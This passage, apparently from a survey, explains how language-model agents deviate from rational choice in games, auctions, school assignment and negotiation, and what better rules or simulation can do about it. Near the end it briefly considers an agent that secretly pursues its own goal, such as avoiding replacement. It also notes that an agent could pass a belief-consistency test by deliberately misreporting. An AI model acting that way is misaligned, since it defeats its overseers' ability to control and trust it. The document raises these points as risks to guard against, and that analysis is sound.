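At a bonus of 2, the agent is indifferent between idling and moderate work, so it idles half the time and the principal earns half of what a perfect agent would deliver. The principal does best with a bonus of about 3.25, well above the point of indifference, because a higher bonus makes the agent idle less often, and up to that level the gain outweighs the extra pay.

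The best bonus depends on λ. With λ = 20, it is about 2.5 and the principal earns 2.95. With λ = 1, it is about 4.35 and the principal earns 2.41. With λ = 0, the agent works in two rounds out of three regardless of the bonus, so the principal should pay nothing and earns 4.

Worst-case planning instead uses a sharp cut-off. A principal who allows for errors of 0.2 pays a bonus of 2.5 and counts on earning 3.0. At that bonus, the logit agent with λ = 5 idles in 27% of rounds and the principal earns only 2.20, because the logit formula gives every action some probability. Worst-case planning can also be too pessimistic. At a bonus of 6, it predicts earnings of 1.6, but the logit agent works hard half the time and the principal earns 2.40.

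### When both sides are imprecise

In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended quantal response to games with several players. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses by a formula such as logit, with payoffs that reflect the other players' actual choice probabilities. Players who move at the same time need this extension, but the contract agent doesn't, because it sees the bonus before it acts.

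In one version of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Row earns 4 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails, and Column earns 1 if they differ. In the Nash equilibrium, Row chooses heads half the time however large its prize for heads, because any other frequency would give Column a clear best reply. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 2, Row chooses heads 72% of the time. Row, who chooses imprecisely, favours heads because of the larger prize, and Column doesn't fully exploit this because Column is imprecise too.

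Language models show a similar attraction. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports on six models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, that reasoned before they chose. When they played Row, their choices responded to their own prize with estimated slopes of 0.33 to 0.36 (standard errors of about 0.1). Nash equilibrium predicts a slope of zero. Quantal response could explain this, but so could a much simpler rule, which is to assume that the opponent chooses at random and go for the larger prize. In two of the settings, Gemini never chose one of its two options when playing Column, although a quantal response equilibrium gives every option some probability.

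### Counting steps of reasoning

In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses without any strategy, usually at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. The standard example is the beauty contest, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to some fraction of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, but if the fraction is two thirds and level-0 players average 50, level 1 picks 33.3, level 2 picks 22.2 and level 3 picks 14.8.

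Cognitive hierarchy models assume instead that each player expects the others to be a mixture of all lower levels. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7.

In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on three games. One was the beauty contest. Another was a payoff table with six actions for each player and no story attached, invented so that the models could not repeat a known solution. The researchers first told each model how many steps its opponent reasoned and asked for the best reply. Most models could find it even when the opponent reasoned several steps deep, and the reasoning models did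 so more reliably. Errors in the beauty contest came mainly from poor arithmetic.

When the researchers let the models decide for themselves how to play the beauty contest, most stopped at three or four steps. Estimates of τ ranged from 3.3 for DeepSeek R1 to 7.1 for o3-mini. These are deeper than the one or two steps that Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, gives as typical of people. But the depth depended on the opponent named in the prompt. The table shows the average step at which a model's written reasoning first reached its final answer, with a cap of 10:

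| Model | Against a human | Against a language model | Against an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Picking a level-2 number is the right reply to a level-1 human, so an agent that makes a shallow choice may still be able to reason more deeply. A τ estimated against one kind of opponent also cannot predict play against another.

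The remaining game was the money request game, in which each of two players requests between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one below the other player's. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20 again, so step-by-step reasoning never settles on an amount. The equilibrium is to randomise over 15 to 20, choosing 15 and 16 a quarter of the time each and 20 only 5% of the time. Against an opponent who plays this way, all six amounts earn 20 on average, so a precise logit player would request each about equally often.

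The language models mostly requested the same amount, or one of a few amounts, in every run. They tended to pick a prominent number, such as one at the end of the range. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0.25 to 0.75 hardly changed this. In the contract game with a bonus of 6, an agent with this habit would always work hard or always work moderately, instead of splitting its rounds evenly between the two. The principal would then earn either 3.2 or 1.6 instead of the predicted 2.40.

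### Combining depth and precision

Some models combine steps of reasoning with logit noise. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version in which level 1 responds to a random opponent, level 2 to level 1's noisy choices and level 3 to level 2's. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, use truncated quantal response equilibrium, which ties the two features together. A player's level k comes from a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and its precision is

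λ_k = γ·k

so players who reason more deeply also choose more precisely. The factor γ allows for some games being harder than others.

Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on 13 games, including zero-sum games, versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, games with a leader and a follower, and games with hidden information. They estimated τ and γ separately for each game. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did best in most games, but larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. Prompting models to reason step by step helped the weaker ones and sometimes distracted the stronger ones.

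Some agents violate the assumed link between depth and precision. If a model consistently stops at two steps against a human, it is shallow and precise, and the formula can represent it only with a large γ. But γ is supposed to describe the game, so a feature of the agent would be mistaken for a feature of the game. A higher τ and a higher γ also both make good actions more likely, so their effects may be hard to separate in the data.

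### A bluffing game and its corrected estimates

A precise-looking estimate of λ can also predict behaviour badly. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimated λ from a game called Strategic Claim. Two players each draw a private number from 1 to 6, claim a number at least that high, and set a threshold at which they will challenge the other's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points. If a player catches a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the accusation is false, the accuser loses 2 and the accused gains 2. In the equilibrium the researchers computed, players who draw 1 or 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest.

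They then asked whether the logit formula could predict if a model would bluff after drawing a 1, 2 or 3. They fitted it on part of the games and tested it on the rest. Its rival was a single number, the model's overall rate of bluffing. The last two columns give the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each method assigned to what the model actually did:

| Model | λ from all claims | Bluffs after drawing 1–3 | Fixed bluff rate | Logit |
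|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 11% | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 29% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 71% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 63% | 52% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 73% | 54% | 50% |

The logit formula did no better than a coin toss for most models, and the λ fitted to this decision was close to zero. The fixed rate did better every time without using the payoffs. Some errors also had a pattern that logit noise would not produce. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time when it drew a 1, 82% when it drew a 2 and 88% when it drew a 3, although bluffing should become less attractive as the number rises.

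This failure does not show that quantal response fails in general. The researchers took the payoffs in their formula from a simpler version of the game than the one the models played, and any formula would predict poorly with the wrong payoffs. They also used fixed rules of thumb in place of the opponent's actual choice probabilities, so they did not test a full quantal response equilibrium.

The same project also tried a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Every model with usable data cooperated in at least 85% of rounds, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 99.5%. Yet the estimate of λ was zero for all of them, which would mean that they cooperated and defected at random. The logit formula can never make the action with the lower payoff the more likely one. By the researchers' measure, defection had the higher payoff against a partner who kept cooperating, so the closest the formula could get to steady cooperation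 was a 50% chance of cooperating.

The figures above come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version gave Kimi K2 a λ of 1.10 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and described its defections as strategic. But 78% of its answers were empty because the model had used up its token allowance on hidden reasoning, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. The estimate for Claude Haiku in Strategic Claim rose from about 0.05 to 0.53 after the researchers restored missing rounds and widened the list of possible claims. Anyone who fits λ to an agent should read the raw answers first, then check whether the result predicts new rounds better than a simple average.

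### Error or preference?

Steady cooperation might be a mistake, but it might also reflect a concern for the other player. Choices at a single set of payoffs often cannot settle which. Suppose an agent works hard in 73% of rounds at a bonus of 7 and moderately in the rest. If it cares only about the stated reward, its λ is 2.5. But training may have given it a dislike of long tasks that acts like an extra cost of 0.2 for hard work. In that case its λ is 5, and it behaves identically at this bonus. Other bonuses reveal the difference:

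| Share of rounds with hard work | b = 6 | b = 7 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only, λ = 2.5 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Extra cost of 0.2, λ = 5 | 27% | 73% | 95% |

At a bonus of 6, the principal would earn about 2.4 from the imprecise agent and 2.0 from the reluctant one. The comparison works only if λ stays the same across bonuses. Even then, no data can separate λ from the scale of the payoffs, because doubling every payoff and halving λ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

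In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) set the scale by making the agent's preference weights add up to 1. The weights cover money, inequality and a simulated environment, and another parameter splits the weight on money between the agent and its partner. They also fit logit precision and four other sources of error: discounting later rounds, looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and choosing at random.

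Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 made choices in three games, one about contributing to a common good, one about avoiding a shared loss and one about harvesting a limited resource. Each game had 500 scenarios with different payoffs. The partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt, so a wrong guess about the partner could not be mistaken for a preference. The models also completed standard one-off choice tasks, such as dividing money.

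The models' measured preferences differed between the two methods. In the one-off tasks, all three models valued a partner's money about as much as their own. In the games, they gave it almost no weight, and they usually cared less about the environment too. Poor planning can't explain this, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models kept more money than their choices in the one-off tasks implied. A company that measures its agent's priorities with a questionnaire may therefore misjudge how the agent will act.

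The fitted parameters carried over only partly between games. A model fitted in one game had some success at predicting choices in another. But when Abels and colleagues instructed the agents to care only about the environment, the fitted weight on the environment averaged 0.99 in the shared-loss game, 0.88 in the contribution game and 0.42 in the resource game. The estimate alone is not enough to tell whether the agents followed the instruction less well in the resource game or the model misdescribes their errors there.

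Wrong beliefs are another possible cause of a bad choice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that requires no assumption about what the agent wants. The researcher asks the agent how likely a claim is to be true, then watches what it does. If the agent acts on the probability it states, its mix of actions at a given stated probability should be the same whether or not the claim is true. If the mix differs, the agent is using information that its answer left out. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass the test by misreporting on purpose.

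### Mistakes that ignore the stakes

Logit choice assumes that an agent makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose, so it doesn't suit an agent that idles equally often whatever the bonus. Abels and colleagues allow for errors that don't depend on the stakes with a lapse rate, the share of decisions in which the agent ignores payoffs and picks an action at random.

A principal can lose money by confusing such errors with logit noise. Suppose an agent idles in 7.6% of rounds at a bonus of 3.25 and works moderately in nearly all the others. If the idling is logit noise with λ = 5, cutting the bonus to 2.5 raises idling to 27% and lowers the principal's earnings from 2.51 to 2.20. If the agent idles in 7.6% of rounds whatever the bonus, the same cut raises earnings to 2.77.

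The principal could find out by trying the lower bonus. However, it sees only whether each task succeeds, and the success rate at 2.5 would be 29% in one case and 37% in the other. Telling these apart reliably would take a few hundred rounds. An outsider who can see the idling in the agent's logs would need far fewer.

### Settings, wording and versions

Part of an agent's randomness comes from its temperature setting. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a language model saw the colour of a ball and had to infer which of two boxes it came from. The estimated λ was 8.93 at a temperature of 1, 13.25 at 0.5 and practically infinite at 0. The paper concludes that the choices fit quantal response. This may be because the software that draws the model's words uses a similar formula, with temperature in the role of 1/λ. In Strategic Claim, by contrast, Claude Haiku's bluffing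 showed no clear trend between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, though Pechon-Elkins and Chun played only ten games at each setting.

The wording of the prompt can matter more. Pechon-Elkins and Chun presented the bluffing game as a story about claims and challenges, in formal language, and as a bare list of payoffs, keeping the payoffs the same. Claude Haiku bluffed in 58% to 59% of cases under all three versions. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of cases under the story, 67% under the formal version and 65% under the bare list. The versions also differed in whether they used the word "bluff" and in how they displayed the permitted claims, so the story may not be the cause. But a λ estimated from the story version would have been useless for predicting GPT-4o-mini's choices under the other two. Jia and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o appeared to reason more deeply when the prompt gave it female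 traits than when it gave it male ones.

An estimate of λ can also become obsolete when a developer retires the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o-mini after Pechon-Elkins and Chun had collected their data, and Google scheduled Gemini 2.0 Flash for shutdown in March 2026. A buyer who switches to a newer version would have to estimate λ again.

### Do models of human error carry over?

Teo doubts that models of human error will suit language models. Behavioural economics often describes a person's choice as the textbook solution plus a correction, which Teo calls δ and attributes to the limits of human computation. Because a language model's training data includes textbooks, it can retrieve the solution to a well-known game without calculating it, so Teo expects its δ to be close to zero there. In an unfamiliar game, its δ should differ from a person's because it is shaped by patterns in the training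 data.

Teo proposes four tests to tell whether a set of deviations looks human:

- **Dependence on context.** Human deviations should vary with features such as the stakes or who the opponent is, at a significance level of 5%.
- **Asymmetry.** They should lean in the direction that a known bias predicts, with a skewness above 0.5 in size.
- **Dependence on the past.** In repeated games, a person's last choice should help predict the next one even when the state of the game is known. For a language model, it should not.
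- **Stability under rewording.** Across at least five equivalent descriptions of a game, human deviations should vary little, with a standard deviation below 20% of the mean. Those of a model that retrieves text should vary more.

Teo has not run these tests, and presents the paper as a framework "written ahead of empirical follow-up". The existing evidence fits the theory poorly. Teo's literature survey includes a study by Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. Few games have a better-known textbook solution, yet GPT-3.5 was further from it than people were. Most of the models that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested also stopped well short of the equilibrium in the beauty contest, a game that is just as familiar.

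Teo expects a language model's δ not to respond to how the prompt describes the opponent, yet o3 used about two steps of reasoning against an opponent described as human and ten against one described as an expert. A defender could reply that these were sensible answers to different opponents, not deviations. Whether they count as deviations depends on the baseline, which Teo allows to be a Nash equilibrium in one game and a level-k or quantal response prediction in another. The same choice can therefore count as an error or as correct play.

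We can roughly apply the rewording test to the three versions of the bluffing game by treating the bluff rate as the deviation. Across the versions, the standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate is about 70% of its mean, which fits Teo's description of a model that retrieves text. Claude Haiku's is about 1% of its mean, well within the range Teo expects of people. The test requires more than three versions, but the results differ so much that one model of error is unlikely to fit both language models.

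## Can simpler rules or added reasoning steps make imperfect agents choose well?

Someone who cannot predict an agent's errors may still be able to prevent them. The organiser of an auction or a school admissions scheme can choose rules that make the best action easy to find, and the agent's operator can add software that works out where each action would lead. Both approaches have improved language models' choices in experiments, though much of the evidence comes from models that are now old.

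### Why a truthful bid is best in a second-price auction

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, every bidder submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 30 to a bidder. Its payoff depends on its own bid and on the highest bid among the others:

| Own bid | Highest other bid is 20 | Highest other bid is 27 | Highest other bid is 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
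| 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 3 | −5 |

A bid of 25 misses a profit of 3 in the middle column, and a bid of 40 wins at a loss of 5 in the last. A bid of 30 never does worse than these or any other bid, because a bidder's own bid determines only whether the bidder wins, while the others' bids determine the price. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, trace this argument to the economist William Vickrey in 1961. Rules are called strategy-proof if honest reporting is a best response whatever the others do, so an agent under such rules doesn't need to predict its opponents.

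Small underbids cost the bidder very little. Suppose two rivals bid their true values, which are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50. A bidder with a value of 30 then earns 3.60 on average by bidding 30. Its average earnings fall by about 0.01 if it bids 29, 0.27 if it bids 25 and 1.80 if it bids 15. An agent that learns from its own results would therefore be slow to notice that it bids slightly too low. The seller can lose much more. If all three bidders underbid by 5, the same bidder wins, but the average price falls from about 25 to about 20.

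### Making the best choice obvious

A truthful bid may not look best to the bidder, because a bid of 25 could win at a price near zero while the truthful bid of 30 could lose. To see that 30 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two against the same opposing bids, one case at a time.

In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called obvious strategy-proofness. At any point where an agent could first depart from the recommended strategy, the worst outcome of following it must be at least as good as the best outcome of departing. The sealed-bid auction fails this test, because the worst payoff from bidding 30 is 0 and the best payoff from bidding 25 is almost 30.

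A rising-price clock auction passes this test. The price rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which its last rival left. The recommended strategy is to stay until the price reaches the bidder's own value for the item. When the price is 20, a bidder that values the item at 30 gets 0 by leaving. If it stays and plans to leave at 30, the worst it can get is also 0. Once the price is 30, leaving gives 0 and staying can't give more.

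If everyone follows the recommended strategy, the clock auction and the sealed-bid auction sell the item to the same bidder at nearly the same price. A perfect agent would gain nothing from the clock auction, so any improvement from using it comes from preventing mistakes.

### Sealed bids and clocks compared

Zhu and colleagues ran both auctions with four language models from 2024 and early 2025, which they chose because these models still make enough mistakes to study. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were whole dollar amounts drawn at random from $0 to $49. Nobody told the bidders in the clock auction when a rival left. The table shows the average difference between bid and value:

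| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models bid too low on average, whereas people in similar experiments tend to bid too high. Some sealed bids were $10 to $20 away from the bidder's value, and switching to a clock auction largely removed these large gaps. A clock auction stops before the winner reveals its limit, so only the losing bidders' choices can be checked fully. On average, the losing bidders dropped out within $0.33 to $1.16 of their values.

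These results do not prove that obviousness in Li's sense caused the improvement. In an experiment with people, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (cited by Zhu and colleagues) separated the effects of a clock auction's features. Seeing the clock and learning when others left both helped, but bidding step by step had no significant effect of its own.

### A habit from another kind of auction

Each agent wrote a short plan before it bid. When a plan named an amount, the bid matched it almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. The knowing-doing gap seen in the button-pressing experiments was therefore almost absent here, and the agents' mistakes came from the plans themselves.

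The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This would be sensible in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, so a truthful bid never earns anything. Bidding just below value was the main idea in 63% of Gemini's plans for second-price auctions, 38% of GPT-4o's, 37% of Claude's and only 2% of Gemma's. Three quarters of Gemma's plans contained no rule based on the item's value, and many were simply about avoiding overpaying. Gemma's bids under these plans averaged $6.05 below value.

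The researchers also had GPT-4o bid in auctions where the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. GPT-4o hardly responded to the payment rule, even though the prompt stated it, and bid between 82% and 88% of its value under all three rules. In equilibrium, three bidders with values like these would bid two thirds of their value under the first-price rule, their full value under the second-price rule and twice their value under the third-price rule.

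### One reassurance about rejection

Changing the format of an auction or an admissions scheme may be costly, so Zhu and colleagues also tested changing only the wording. One test used deferred acceptance, a procedure that assigns students to schools. Each student ranks the schools and applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. If a student with higher priority applies later, the school drops the one it holds. The process ends when no school rejects anyone.

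An honest ranking is always best for the student. A student rejected by their first choice can still take a place at their second from anyone with lower priority, so they lose nothing by listing their favourite school first. Under the older Boston mechanism, schools fill their places permanently in each round, so a student rejected by their first choice can miss out on their second as well.

Four agents, acting as students, ranked four schools. The prompt gave each agent its true order of preference, so the agent only had to copy that order. The prompt also listed which schools most applicants favoured, which is irrelevant to the best ranking. On average, the models put 4.2% of the pairs of schools in the wrong order, or about one wrong pair in every four rankings. Adding to the prompt that "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and that the ranking sets only the order of consideration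 reduced the error rate to 0.2%.

In the sealed-bid auction, a similar statement, that a bid determines whether agents win but not what they pay, reduced the average distance between bid and value from $3.20 to $1.95. A prompt that laid out what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29, and the school version of that prompt cut ranking errors to 1.7%. The auction version also stated that the bid doesn't set the price, so the experiment can't show whether the list of cases or this fact helped the agents.

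### Extra thinking that made choices worse

More reasoning did not always help. Asking the students which school they would try next if their first choice rejected them raised ranking errors from 4.2% to 7.8%. Gemma's errors rose from 2.6% to 12.7%, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed.

Asking agents to think about their opponents also made their choices worse. When the researchers asked bidders what the others were likely to do, the average distance between bid and value rose from $3.16 to $3.93. In the school experiment, errors rose to 5.1% with this kind of question, and to 9.1% when agents also had to consider what others expected of them. Under strategy-proof rules, an agent that acts on a belief about its opponents can't do better than it would by reporting honestly.

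One prompt about opponents was an exception. Bidders were told that everyone was rational and knew the others were too, and were then asked whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would converge on. Errors fell to $2.13, and the plans mentioned opponents less often. The question may have helped because it suggests that such a strategy exists.

### Better bids without better explanations

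Zhu and colleagues also searched the plans for phrases that showed an understanding of the rules, to see whether better bids came with better explanations. None of the 600 plans written after the statement about winning and paying repeated its point, and mentions of the payment rule did not become more common. When a prompt asked bidders to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but there was no clear change in the bids.

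An auctioneer who judged the prompts by the agents' explanations would therefore have chosen the wrong one. The phrase search is a crude measure, though, and a second language model that labelled a sample of plans agreed only moderately with the automatic labels. The plans were also only a few dozen words long and may not describe the computation that produced the bid.

The statistical evidence for the two helpful auction prompts is suggestive rather than firm. Treated as comparisons planned in advance, the improvements have p-values of 0.015 and 0.017. But the researchers tested twenty prompts, and about one in twenty useless prompts would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. After correction for all twenty tests, both p-values rise to 0.068, just above the threshold. Both prompts also failed a stricter check that treats the four models as only four observations. That check can hardly detect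 anything, because even a useless prompt would appear to help all four models one time in sixteen by luck. These tests cover the auctions but not the school rankings.

### Stronger models and a misleading description

The same team repeated the auctions with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the ordinary description, the models' bids differed from the true value by only $0.03 on average, so there was nothing for the helpful prompts to fix. Many of the models' plans included a formal proof that a truthful bid was best.

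A different description of the same rule caused large errors in Claude Sonnet 5. Bidders were told, correctly, that the highest rival bid would set their "price to win". Claude Sonnet 5 often mistook this for a first-price auction and derived the equilibrium bid for that format, which is two thirds of the bidder's value. Its average error rose from zero to $8.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

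Claude Sonnet 5 was also sensitive to wording in the clock auction. It dropped out at a price about $2.12 away from its value when the prompt described bidders' values as related, compared with $0.49 when it described them as independent. An auctioneer who expects capable agents may therefore gain little from a simpler format, but should test the auction's description on the models likely to take part.

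### When no obvious version exists

Deferred acceptance can be turned into a series of simple questions if the schools' priorities are similar enough. In the experiment, students A and B had priority over C and D at every school. A came first at two schools and B at the other two. A is asked whether its favourite school is one of those where it comes first. If A says yes, it gets the place at once. If A truthfully says no, it will end up with something at least as good.

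The models answered most of these questions correctly. GPT-4o made no mistakes in 188 decisions, Gemini made none in 179, Gemma made 3 in 210, and Claude made 16 in 194. These rates are not comparable with the ranking errors above, because answering one question wrongly is a different kind of error from putting two schools in the wrong order. The experiment therefore does not show that the questions work better than a full ranking.

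Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no such version exists for school priorities in general. With one place per school, the procedure above works only if no school ranks three students in the order Ann, Ben, Cara while another ranks Cara above Ann. Schools that give priority to children who live nearby will often violate this condition, since Ann may live near one school and Cara near the other. An honest ranking is still best for every student, but an authority can only explain this, since it cannot make it obvious in Li's sense.

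The contract game has a similar difficulty because success depends on chance. At a bonus of 7, hard work earns the agent 2.4 on average but can also lose it 3.2, while idling always earns 0. A fixed payment for hard work would remove this risk, but the principal can't see how hard the agent works.

### Searching for a reply to one's own strategy

Bargaining and most competitive games have no strategy that is best whatever the others do. An agent's owner can still add a program that tests the model's suggestions before the agent acts. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, built three such programs around Llama 2, a model from 2023. All of them work in rounds:

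1. The program starts with an initial strategy, such as a set of moves the model suggested or chosen at random.
2. It tells the model that the opponent is likely to play one of the moves found so far and asks for a reply.
3. It uses the replies and the game's payoffs to build a new strategy, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

In two of the programs, step 3 plays the replies against earlier moves and keeps the best-scoring replies. One uses only the latest round, and the other gives equal weight to all earlier rounds. The remaining program keeps a list of moves, to which it adds the model's most frequent reply in each round, and computes an equilibrium among the moves on the list.

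The researchers measured each program's exploitability, where lower is better. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides troops among battlefields and tries to win more of them than the other. In Tennis Coach, each decides the order in which four players of different ability compete. In the all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize.

| What the program prepares for | Colonel Blotto | Tennis Coach | All-pay auction |
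|---|---|---|---|
| The latest round only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| All earlier rounds equally | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Equilibrium among listed moves | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

Preparing only for the latest round led to cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each new strategy beat the one before it but could lose to an older one, and the pattern repeated every three rounds, so the quality of the result depends on when the program stops. In this game, an exploitability of 1 means an opponent who knows the strategy can always win.

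On its own, the model tended to leave battlefields empty in Colonel Blotto, which made winning difficult or impossible. The two programs that use more than the latest round beat the plain model in both Colonel Blotto and Tennis Coach. In the all-pay auction, no program was clearly better. The equilibrium program was the hardest of the three to exploit, but it only tied with the plain model and lost to a version prompted to reason about its opponent first.

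Kempinski and colleagues also prove that an idealised form of the equilibrium program always finds a true equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting every possible move. The proof relies on the list eventually containing every move, so it gives little reason to expect good results after a few rounds. By the time the list is complete, the program could have computed the equilibrium without a language model. The method also needs a simulator with the exact payoffs, which a firm may not have for a real negotiation.

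### Rehearsing a negotiation

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no negotiating policy is best against every opponent. The proof builds on an example in which a seller accepts an offer only if it comes with a particular phrase. No buyer can know the phrase in advance, and another seller might insist on a different one. Liu, Wang and colleagues are a different team from the one that trained the hard-bargaining buyer.

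An agent that repeatedly meets the same opponent could learn the opponent's habits instead. In one test, two Gemini 2.5 Flash models negotiated 20 times and could read the record of every earlier negotiation, but their results in the last five negotiations were mostly similar to those in the first five.

Liu and colleagues therefore had the agent simulate the negotiation before sending each message. The agent devises five strategies and writes a message for each. Another language model reads the earlier negotiations, describes the opponent's habits and plays the opponent. The program simulates the rest of the conversation for each of the five messages, then sends the one that led to the best result.

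The table shows the gain over plain prompting when an item cost the seller 43 and the buyer could spend up to 63. The opponent was always Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains are in the paper's reward points:

| Model and role | Longer thinking | Rehearsal within a single response | Rehearsal with a separate simulated opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
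| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | n/a | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | n/a | +5.3 | +14.7 |

The separate simulated opponent gave the largest gain in every row, but Claude's benefit is uncertain because the margins of error are between 1.5 and 3.1 points. Letting a model think for longer sometimes made it do worse than plain prompting. In a second game, where both sides could profit by trading goods, their combined result was highest when both used the full method.

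The method's success depends on how accurately it imitates the opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that errors in predicting the opponent's replies add up over its turns. They conclude that, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, an agent playing its best strategy against the simulated opponent loses at most the sum of these errors. This limit appears to be too low by a factor of two. Suppose the real opponent would accept offer A with probability 0.55 and offer B with probability 0.46, while the simulated one would accept them with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51. Each prediction is off by 0.05, but the agent chooses B and loses 0.09, which exceeds the limit of 0.05.

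The method also takes a lot of computation. In a negotiation of up to ten messages, an agent that speaks second may generate about 40 imaginary messages before it sends its first real one. The program can run the five rehearsals at the same time, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computation.

An opponent might also exploit the method, which imitates fictitious play, where a player best responds to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. An agent that did this exactly would be a mean-based learner. As in the contract game, an opponent could then be generous for a while and later profit from the agent's outdated expectations. The method did well in Liu and colleagues' tests against several adaptive opponents, but none of those had been designed to exploit this weakness.

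### Are incentives wasted on agents that do not maximise?

In the auction experiments, changes in wording substantially changed the agents' bids, even though the payoffs were identical under every description. A perfect maximiser would have bid the same each time. A sceptic could take this as some evidence that designing incentives for such agents is pointless.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that developers should use the economic theory of principals and agents when one AI agent hands tasks to others and can't fully observe their work. They discuss a version of the objection that such agents may not be rational, and reply that economists assume rationality as a deliberate simplification, even though people often depart from it. They add that developers explicitly train and deploy language-model agents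 to optimise objectives, so the assumption may suit these agents better than it suits people.

The second part of this reply is weak because the training objective may not match the payoff stated in a prompt. GPT-4o's bids show that a model can have the payoffs in its prompt and still follow a habit from elsewhere.

An incentive can be worthwhile even if the agent responds to it only occasionally. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a gold mine yields $2,000 if the worker finds gold and $500 otherwise. The chance of finding gold is two thirds with hard work and one third without it. A $100 bonus for finding gold is just enough to make hard work worthwhile for the worker. If the worker responds to the bonus, the employer's expected profit rises from $1,000 to $1,433, but if the worker still shirks, it falls to $967. If the worker would always shirk without a bonus, the employer gains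 by offering one as long as it leads to hard work more than about 7% of the time.

The bonus still has to change the agent's behaviour. Paying it to the owner of a language-model agent does not affect the agent's choices unless the owner mentions the bonus in the prompt, trains the agent on it or reacts to it in some other way.

Rauba and colleagues also point out that a designer can limit what an agent is able to do, as well as reward good choices. These limits work even on an agent that ignores incentives. An auction site could ask each agent only for the item's value and place that bid automatically, and a firm could have a program block any contract with a negative expected profit. Limits matter most in the case that worries Rauba and colleagues, where an agent secretly pursues a goal of its own, such as avoiding replacement. A designer who doesn't know the agent's goal can't calculate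 a bonus large enough to outweigh it, but can still deny the agent access to the payment system.
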